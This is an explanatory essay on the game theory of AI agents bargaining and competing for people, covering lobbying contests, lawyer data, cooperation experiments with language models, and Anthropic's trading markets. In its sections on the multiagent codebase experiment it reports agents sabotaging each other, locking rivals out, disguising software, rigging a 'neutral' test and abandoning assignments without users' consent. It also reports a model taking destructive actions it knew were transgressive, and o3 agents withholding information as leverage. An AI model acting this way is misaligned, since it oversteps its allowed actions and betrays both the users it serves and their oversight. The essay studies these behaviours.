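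Limited reasoning does not always help either. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who each choose a machine to play for them. They want the highest average payoff and, among machines that earn the same, prefer the one with the fewest states. Cooperation cannot be the outcome in his model, which has no last round. Roughly, a machine that never needs to retaliate can save a state by dropping its ability to retaliate, and its rival can then exploit it.

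### Spending more to win the same prize

Agents can also use their skill to compete for a prize of fixed size. Suppose two firms lobby for a contract worth 100, spending e₁ and e₂. Firm 1 wins with probability e₁^r/(e₁^r + e₂^r), where r measures how strongly the odds respond to spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

Firm 1 should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. By calculus, this happens when

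100 × r × e₁^(r−1) × e₂^r / (e₁^r + e₂^r)² = 1

Firm 2 faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount, e. The left side then simplifies to 100r/(4e), which gives e = 25r. If r is 1, each firm spends 25, and their combined spending equals half the prize. If r is 2, each spends 50, and their combined spending equals the whole prize. The formula no longer gives an equilibrium when r is above 2, because each firm would spend more than it could expect to win.

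The firms would do better to spend nothing and toss a coin for the contract. But if one firm spends nothing, the other can win for certain by spending a token amount, so an agreement to toss a coin would need enforcement.

Now suppose both firms hire AI agents that make every unit of lobbying three times as effective. Firm 1's chance of winning becomes (3e₁)^r/((3e₁)^r + (3e₂)^r). The multiplier cancels, so each firm still spends 25r and wins half the time.

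It does not cancel if only one firm has such an agent. With r at 1, each firm spends 18.75, and the firm with the agent wins three times in four. Its expected profit rises from 25 to 56.25, while its rival's falls from 25 to 6.25. If an agent costs 10 to hire, the expected profits are as follows:

| | Firm 2 hires no agent | Firm 2 hires an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 hires no agent** | 25 each | Firm 1: 6.25, Firm 2: 46.25 |
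| **Firm 1 hires an agent** | Firm 1: 46.25, Firm 2: 6.25 | 15 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by hiring an agent, whatever the other does, so both hire and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had, which is the price of the agent. The loss could be larger if better agents made the outcome depend less on luck and so raised r, because the firms would then also spend more on lobbying. It would be smaller if the effort had some value of its own, as when rival bidders improve their products.

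### The evidence from lawyers

People have long hired skilled agents for their disputes. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) tests whether lawyers create a dilemma of this kind. Its main data come from pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire workers from 1978 to 1995. Under the state's final-offer arbitration, each side proposed a pay rise and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two. The table gives the employer's success rate in 814 cases.

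| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer has no lawyer** | 41% (61 cases) | 19% (253 cases) |
| **Employer has a lawyer** | 71% (79 cases) | 45% (421 cases) |

Each side did much better with a lawyer if the other side had none. When both had lawyers, the employer's success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate when neither did.

Ashenfelter and colleagues accounted for both sides' proposals in the 620 cases that recorded them, because parties with lawyers might have won more often simply by asking for less. Having a lawyer was still associated with about a 25-percentage-point higher chance of winning for either side, equivalent to moving the arbitrator's preferred pay rise by more than two percentage points in that side's favour. A union's lawyer typically cost about $5,000 and an employer's up to $15,000, while a permanent 1% rise for a single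 officer was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000. Hiring a lawyer was therefore worthwhile for each side once the group had five to ten workers.

The parties increasingly acted on this incentive. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% of cases between 1990 and 1995. By the end of the period, each side used a lawyer about 90% of the time.

Results from elsewhere look similar, though the incentives are less clear. In a Pittsburgh system for civil claims, arbitrators awarded plaintiffs 60% of their claim when neither side had a lawyer and 65% when both did. A plaintiff who alone had a lawyer won 82%, but would keep about 55% after the usual one-third fee, slightly less than when neither side had a lawyer. If the defendant had a lawyer, a plaintiff without one won 24%, while a plaintiff with one would keep about 43% after the fee. These plaintiffs therefore had reason to hire a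 lawyer mainly because the defendant might. Data on dismissed workers and child custody also showed gains from having a lawyer, but fathers who hired one may have wanted custody more.

Lawyers were not assigned to cases at random, so some of their apparent advantage may come from turning away weak cases. Ashenfelter and colleagues consider this less of a problem in pay disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. They also cite randomised studies of other legal proceedings, which tend to find that access to a lawyer helps. But the New Jersey data include only disputes that reached arbitration, so they cannot show how often lawyers helped the parties settle beforehand.

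Some evidence suggests that lawyers initially moderated their clients' demands. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with lawyers offered pay rises about 0.6 percentage points higher than other employers did, which narrowed the gap between the two sides. This effect later disappeared, and unions with lawyers did not moderate their demands in any period. Some employers and unions avoid a race to hire lawyers by agreeing to fast-track hearings that exclude them.

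### Do shopping agents fit the pattern?

In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist's AI agent offers to call an internet provider and ask for a lower bill. The article warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. This would match the lawyers' case only if an agent helped against an opponent without one, the advantage cancelled out when both sides had agents, and the agents cost more than any remaining benefit.

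Some evidence supports a one-sided advantage. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an experiment in which AI models bargained as buyers and sellers, found that access to a more powerful model could lead to better deals. Weaker seller agents earned up to 14% less profit than in evenly matched negotiations, according to *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a summary of the experiment by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. But this experiment compares strong agents with weak ones, whereas the lawyer study compares having an agent with having none.

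Shoppers may also be starting at a disadvantage. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* reports that users of Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, spent about 35% more than other customers, according to the company's chief executive. Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, since people who planned to buy more may have been more likely to use it. But if sellers already have capable agents, a shopper who gets one is catching up, like a New Jersey union that hires a lawyer when the employer already has one. This is true only if the agent really works for the shopper. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* notes that this depends on design choices developers are making now.

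Two further differences could make the race less wasteful than the one between lawyers. An AI agent may cost far less than a lawyer, and in the lobbying example the only loss from hiring agents was their price. Shopping agents can also find trades that people would have missed, while lawyers in a dispute over a single pay rise mostly affect who gets the money.

But the advantages need not cancel. Suppose a seller's agent can move the terms of a sale by 6 in the seller's favour, a shopper's agent can move them by 4 in the shopper's favour, and each agent costs 1. Both sides will use their agents, since either would lose more than 1 by going without. After paying for the agents, the seller is 1 better off than in a sale without them, and the shopper is 3 worse off. The shopper would welcome an agreement not to use agents, but the seller would have no reason to accept it.

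## What do today's AI models do when their tasks or payoffs conflict?

The agents in the price game have a known objective, their firm's profit. A language model acting as a delegate is guided by both its principal's instructions and a disposition from training, meaning how it tends to act when it isn't given a goal. For example, a shop's owner might tell a model to maximise profit and find that it still splits every gain evenly with the other side.

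A model may therefore reproduce the conflict between its principals, reduce it or add a new one. Its choices alone do not show which it has done. In the price game, an agent told to maximise its own firm's profit obeys by picking Low. If both firms instead tell their agents to maximise the firms' combined profit, High is the best choice whatever the other agent does, because it raises the combined profit from 14 to 20 if the other agent picks High, and from 10 to 14 if the other picks Low. An agent that picks Low is then disobeying. Interpreting an experiment thus requires knowing what goal the researchers gave the models, and in several experiments they did not give one.

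### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a direct test of conflicting assignments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared server, each in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The agents had administrator rights on the server, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

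With every model, the agents soon took one another's work for deliberate obstruction. They began to sabotage it while protecting their own, for example by locking one another out and disguising their software as a rival's. The assignments made the agents compete, because the server could run only one of the three versions, but Anthropic had not told them to sabotage anyone.

Anthropic classified the episodes' endings as force (one agent shut the others out), passivity (all but one gave up) or truce (all three agreed on a resolution). Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the more powerful Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes.

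The stronger models did better when judged by the final outcome. However, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating, and some of their truces came about only after one agent had won by force and later reversed its victory. Mythos 5's 98% therefore does not mean that it was almost always peaceful. Anthropic concluded that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action more quickly.

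A truce can also fail the people who set the tasks. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. In one, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded and dropped their assignments without their users' agreement. An endless fight, however, might have left all three users without a working program. In other episodes, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. The Center on Long-Term Risk posts describe this kind of check with humans as a way to avoid conflicts that no principal would endorse.

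Anthropic tested only its own models and reported the results itself. The test combined incompatible tasks with the power to lock others out. That combination is probably rare in ordinary use, so the results do not show how often agents sabotage one another in practice. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but gives no details.

AI models also serve users overzealously outside this experiment. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The model fails here because it pursues its assignment without enough restraint, so making it more obedient to the assignment would not fix the problem.

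### What models do when nobody states a goal

Many other experiments use games from economics with numerical payoffs. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents put in everything, each gets back 32 tokens. But in a group of seven, each token an agent contributes returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to that agent. Without rewards or punishments, each agent therefore earns more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do.

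Each round, the agents also chose between two groups. In one, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The researchers explained the rules but suggested no goal, so the results measure the agents' own dispositions.

Four conventional language models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that people had contributed in a similar experiment. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions, which the conventional models never did.

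Some of the figures conflict with the title's claim that reasoning is to blame. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run. The cooperative models may also have partly misunderstood the game. Llama-3.3-70B gave all 20 tokens partly because, it argued, a larger pool would raise its own payoff. This overlooks the 0.77 it loses on each token it contributes, before any rewards. The experiments date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

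Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a larger comparison that included newer models, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator 0. The models knew the rules, the history of play and that there would be ten rounds. Affonso planned versions with different stated goals but did not run them at scale.

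Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The same models' scores were much closer together in games that test coordination and strategic depth, so skill probably doesn't explain all of the gap in cooperation.

Behaviour also differed in the last round, because nobody can retaliate after it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than half the time through round 9, but never in round 10. It resembles the agent in the repeated price game that undercuts only in month 100. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10% to 20%.

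In the last round, a player who cooperates scores 2 points less than by defecting if the opponent cooperates, and 1 point less if the opponent defects. An owner who cared only about their own points would do better with Gemini 3 Pro in that round, while one who also cared about the opponent might prefer Claude. The models had no instructions about whose points mattered, so neither choice went against instructions.

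### What changes when the goal is stated

Giving a model an explicit goal shows how far instructions can override its disposition. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game that economists use to study action on climate change. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, an average of 20 per player, they all keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p, which the players know.

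If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p), where p is the risk of loss. If everyone pays 20, each keeps 20, so the two results are equal when p is one half. With no risk, any payment is wasted. At a risk of 10%, players who pay nothing can expect to keep 36 each, so the group does better without the fund. At 90%, they can expect to keep only 4 each, so the group does better if everyone pays 20.

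The researchers first gave the models no goal. Four of the five models paid about 20 at every positive level of risk, while xAI's Grok 4.20 usually paid much more. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. These payments helped nobody, so generosity cannot explain them.

The researchers then told the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average total each player paid, out of 40.

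| | No goal stated, no risk | Own payoff as goal, no risk | Own payoff as goal, 10% risk | Own payoff as goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The instruction stopped most of the wasted payments. It came with more neutral wording, which had made little difference on its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid about 20 when the risk was 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and the equal share when it was high.

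A very cautious player might give up 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, so payments at that level of risk do not prove that a model ignored its instructions. Caution cannot justify Grok 4.20's payments at zero risk, but they may reflect confusion rather than disregard for the goal.

Some models could also identify the better strategy without following it. During games with no stated goal, the researchers separately asked the models whether paying the equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, yet their payments stayed almost the same. Sourbut and colleagues' measure of individual capability is based only on choices, so an agent gets no credit for a best reply it can name but does not play.

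Huynh and colleagues ran ten games per condition and tested one wording of one selfish goal. They did not tell the models to maximise the group's payoff, so it is unclear whether the models were responding to the selfish goal in particular or to being given any goal.

In another experiment, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, always told agents to seek the highest long-term reward but varied how much history they could see. Two or three copies of a model played one of four social dilemmas. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, up to a limit of 500 rounds.

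An agent that pursues long-term profit has good reason to cooperate with a rival that would retaliate. In a price game with the same odds and no upper limit on rounds, an agent would expect to play 100 rounds. If both agents always pick High, each firm can expect to earn 1,000. If one agent undercuts in the first round and both prices stay Low from then on, its firm can expect 12 + 99 × 5 = 507.

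Showing the models more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but only 20.6% when it could see 80. In a game of trust, cooperation by Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, and its reward fell too. The payoffs and the stated goal stayed the same, so the agents lost more than their conflict of interest required.

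The content of the history mattered more than its length. When the researchers replaced the real record with an invented one full of cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, much of the cooperation returned. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that agents given a long record keep seeing both for many rounds. Cooperation often fell less when the agents did not reason step by step before choosing.

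The researchers also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of long-term reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, although the examples came from only one of them. But 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to plan ahead. The study covers seven openly available models, with only three runs per setting.

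### Failure under a shared goal

Agents can also fail to cooperate when their goals do not conflict. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue. The agents earned revenue by completing tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Any agent could ask for a piece, and any holder could send a copy without losing its own or paying anything. A public directory showed which agents held each piece. A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

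OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that total, while the less capable o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table shows the results for five of the eight models as a percentage of the program's total.

| | No automation | Software makes all requests | Software answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
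| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |

When software answered every request, o3 did almost as well as possible, which shows that it could ask for information and use it. The group still failed when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. In 39% of the private notes that o3 wrote before acting, the researchers found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. They found no such plans in the notes of Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody could gain from bargaining.

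The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its group did much worse when software made the requests. Perhaps the software sent more requests than the agents could handle. If so, a low score in that condition does not always mean that a model refused to help.

All ten agents had the same goal from the same source, so whatever caused this failure, it was not conflict inherited from rival principals. The o3 agents resembled an agent in the price game that picks Low after both firms have asked for the highest combined profit. This is a control problem, and better instructions or incentives can reduce it. Giving senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared raised o3's total from 34 tasks to about 100. Telling the agents exactly when to request, send and submit raised it from 34 to about 63.

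Even a faithful delegate should often withhold information from a rival, because sharing it would cost its firm money. o3's failure as a teammate therefore does not show how well it would serve a firm facing a rival.

### Copies of one model and mixed groups

In most of these experiments, models played only with copies of themselves. This is realistic if rival principals buy the same model, but it can produce effects that would be less common among people. When Anthropic let its agents communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

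In another of Anthropic's tests, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. The assistants that book every table in town cause the same problem. Agents built on the same model are more likely to find the same harmful tactic at the same time.

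A model that cooperates with copies of itself may also fail when grouped with a different model. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents almost always contributed exactly 2 per round, which left no margin for error, and the Qwen agent usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents contributed slightly more than they needed to and could make up the shortfall.

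Within a group, whoever contributes less ends up with more, unless a catastrophe is certain to leave everyone with nothing. This could encourage principals to choose the model that causes the failures. Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate agents that copy whichever model is earning more. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B. When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, the resulting groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely to be chosen.

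When agents from a population of 30 met in randomly mixed groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A model that earns more than the rest of its group can still earn less than agents in more successful groups. So how principals compare their agents' results can affect which dispositions spread.

### Capability or training?

These experiments do not support a general rule that more capable models cooperate less. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and group performance (0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1). But they tested only eight models, and with so few, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a real relationship, whether positive or negative.

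The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways besides reasoning, and all their reasoning models came from OpenAI. Affonso's data allow a closer comparison because they include two models both with and without extended reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. Reasoning may therefore matter a lot in some settings, such as the long games in *The Memory Curse*, and hardly at all in others.

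The strongest reason to look beyond capability is that cooperation changed in opposite directions across successive models from two companies. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. If the newer models in both lines were generally more capable, capability alone cannot explain both trends. Differences in training are a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not vary training, so we cannot tell from it which differences mattered.

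Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Yet rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, so the developer alone is a poor predictor of how a particular model will behave.

Cooperation seems to rise with capability among Anthropic's models, but the models faced different opponents. The smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and the larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70%. The larger models played only scripted opponents, with one trial per pairing, while the Haiku models also played other language models, some of which almost always defected. Claude models tend to respond in kind. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent defected, so it might have cooperated less against the opponents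 that Haiku faced. The trial counts for the two parts of the experiment also sum to more than the study's reported total.

The sabotage experiment has a similar limitation. Anthropic's newer models reached more truces than its older ones, but they differed in both training and capability, so either could explain the improvement.

Only Huynh and colleagues tested models on the same game with and without a stated goal, so their experiment separates disposition from obedience most directly. Stating a goal changed most models' behaviour but did not fully determine it. Principals may therefore need to test each new model even if their own aims and instructions stay the same. As Affonso points out, a firm that liked how GPT-4o Mini dealt with suppliers could upgrade to GPT-5 Mini and get a delegate that hardly ever cooperated.

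## Who gains when AI agents bargain for people?

Most of the models in those experiments played for points with no cash value. When an agent gets a better result for a real person, some of the gain may be new value from a trade that would otherwise have been missed, and some may be value that the other side lost.

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle would accept $40 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price between those prices splits a joint gain of $30. At $55 each side gains $15, and at $65 the seller gains $25 and the buyer $5.

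Pushing for a better price can benefit one side while reducing the combined gain. Suppose the buyer would certainly accept $55 but has only a 70% chance of accepting $65. If the seller's agent insists on $65, the seller's average gain rises from $15 to $17.50, while the buyer's falls from $15 to $3.50. The combined gain falls from $30 to $21 because 30% of such sales no longer happen. If the seller cares only about money, a faithful agent will insist on $65.

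When a deal has several terms, agents can also create value by trading one term for another, which negotiation researchers call logrolling. Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about the move-in date and the length of the lease. Getting their preferred date is worth 10 points to the tenant and 4 to the landlord, and getting their preferred length is worth 4 to the tenant and 10 to the landlord. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 7. If the tenant chooses the date and the landlord chooses the length, each gets 10.

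### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold. The agents advertised and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, and the employees could not intervene or approve deals.

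Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and the participants did not know which one until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met and exchanged the goods.

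The models were assigned at random, so this is a cleaner test than the New Jersey pay disputes, in which the parties chose whether to hire a lawyer. The table shows how Anthropic estimated the advantage of having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Transfer from the buyer |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Transfer from the seller |
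| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | New value, or deals taken from others |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant | New value, or sales taken from others |

In two of the markets, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller. The price was $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, so the better agent gained the seller $27 at the buyer's expense.

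The two price effects almost cancel when both sides have Opus. On these estimates, two Opus agents would agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. The advantage comes from having a better agent than the other side, which drives the race to hire better agents.

When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. This $5.55 gap overstates what the buyer lost by having Haiku, because the two kinds of pair may have traded different items. The comparison of the same items puts the loss at $2.45, though Anthropic warns that even this could be too high if Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities.

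A loss of $2.45 is about 12% of the average price of $20.05. In the retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid only around 2% more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched. Second-hand goods may leave more room for haggling, since the value of something like a broken bike is hard to judge.

### Were the extra deals new value?

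Two extra deals per person is a large difference, since the average participant in the real market took part in only about 5.4 deals, counting both purchases and sales. But the agents were competing for the same goods and buyers. If an Opus agent buys a lamp just before a Haiku agent would have, one owner has an extra deal and the other has one fewer. The whole gap could arise this way, with no increase in total trades, if each Opus user made about one deal more than average and each Haiku user about one fewer.

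The number of deals gives no sign that putting stronger agents on both sides enlarged the market. The real market, where every agent was Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199. This is a rough comparison because one of those three was also all Opus.

A trade creates value only if the buyer wants the item more than the seller does, and an agent can misjudge this. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Stanford HAI describes a worse case, in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. This is a control problem, and the buyer would have been better off if the negotiation had failed.

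There is some evidence that the market was worthwhile overall. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Some got rid of things they no longer wanted, and one participant's agent arranged for a colleague to spend a day with the participant's dog. Still, Anthropic had given everyone $100 to spend, and people who say they would pay for a service don't always do so.

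### What the losing side noticed

People with the weaker agent got worse prices but hardly seemed to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by the weaker Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Opus users were also slightly more satisfied with their deals, but chance could easily explain the difference.

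Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, chance could easily explain that split, but so could a real preference for Opus among 60% of users. The survey therefore shows that the disadvantage was not obvious, but not that nobody could detect it. The average fairness scores may also hide some unfair deals, because deals that favour the buyer and deals that favour the seller can average out to 4.

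The disadvantage would probably be harder to see outside an experiment. These participants saw their agents' results in all four markets before they answered, though they did not know which models were involved. An ordinary shopper sees one price and cannot tell what a better agent would have paid.

### Did it help to ask for a tough agent?

Some participants told their agents how to bargain. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", since he would be trading with colleagues. Another told his agent to negotiate hard and open with very low offers. A third asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act from one negotiation to the next, so the agents could follow such requests.

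Yet Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Goods from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage shrank to around $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

This result doesn't rule out a useful effect. Goods from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, close to the 6.6 points for Opus. Anthropic could measure the Opus effect more precisely because it could compare the same person's results with Opus and with Haiku, whereas the aggressive and friendly instructions came from different people with different things to sell. The reported uncertainty for the effect of aggressive instructions ranges from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 18.

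### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a second market, in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy over the summer.

To judge how well each agent had represented its owner, Anthropic asked the owner to rank ten books and compared this ranking with the agent's. For each pair of books, the agent was right if it ranked the same one higher as its owner did. Agents were right on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after a five-minute chat, though the agents were still wrong on nearly two in five pairs.

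According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. An agent might outbargain everyone for a book because it believes the book is its owner's second choice, when it is really the eighth. In this market, the vertical problem, between owner and agent, did more harm than the horizontal problem between agents.

Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the first market, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. But agents told to be ruthless did slightly better for their owners, according to NDTV Profit's summary of Financial Times reporting. More cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book their owner liked less so that everyone would get one.

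Whether the cooperative agents gave up too much depends on the size of the gains and losses, which a ranking does not record. Suppose an agent takes its owner's fourth choice instead of the second, and a colleague who would otherwise have got nothing gets a book. The two people together are probably better off if the owner would have enjoyed both books almost equally, but they may be worse off if the owner loved the second choice and had no interest in the fourth. An owner who wanted everyone to get a book would consider the cooperative agent more faithful than one that took the second choice.

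### A contest of instructions

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), people competed to write instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The contest attracted 278 participants from more than 40 countries. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the sale of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role. Together with an earlier round about a used table, this made 180,098 negotiations. GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current models.

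The chair sale had only one term, its price, while the contracts had several. Agents negotiating a contract could therefore concede on one term in return for a gain on another, which is called logrolling. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and got 500 if there was no deal.

A second model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). An agent could be both warm and dominant. The table shows how much more or less an agent earned, on average, if its instructions scored 50 points higher on one quality and the same on the other.

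| | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chair sale** | $3 more | No clear difference | $3 more | $4 more |
| **Employment contract** | 112 points more | 33 points fewer | No clear difference | 28 points more |
| **Rental contract** | 226 points more | 90 points fewer | No clear difference | No clear difference |

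Warm agents earned less from each contract they signed, but they signed more of them. In the two contract exercises, agents that scored 50 points higher on warmth had deal rates about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Average deal rates were 69% for employment and 63% for rentals.

Reaching agreement mattered so much because the pairs of agents that did so created similar amounts of value. In the employment exercise, pairs that signed a contract earned a combined total of about 4,290 points, which typically varied by less than 100. Pairs that failed to sign earned 1,000. Warmth therefore added value almost entirely by preventing breakdowns. Among pairs that signed, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant link between warmth and the total.

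Breakdowns were costly even in the chair sale, where skill could not increase the total gain from a deal. The average results imply that each sale was worth about $80 more to the two sides together than trading at a used-furniture shop. Yet 32% of the negotiations ended without a sale, even though a price existed that would have suited both principals.

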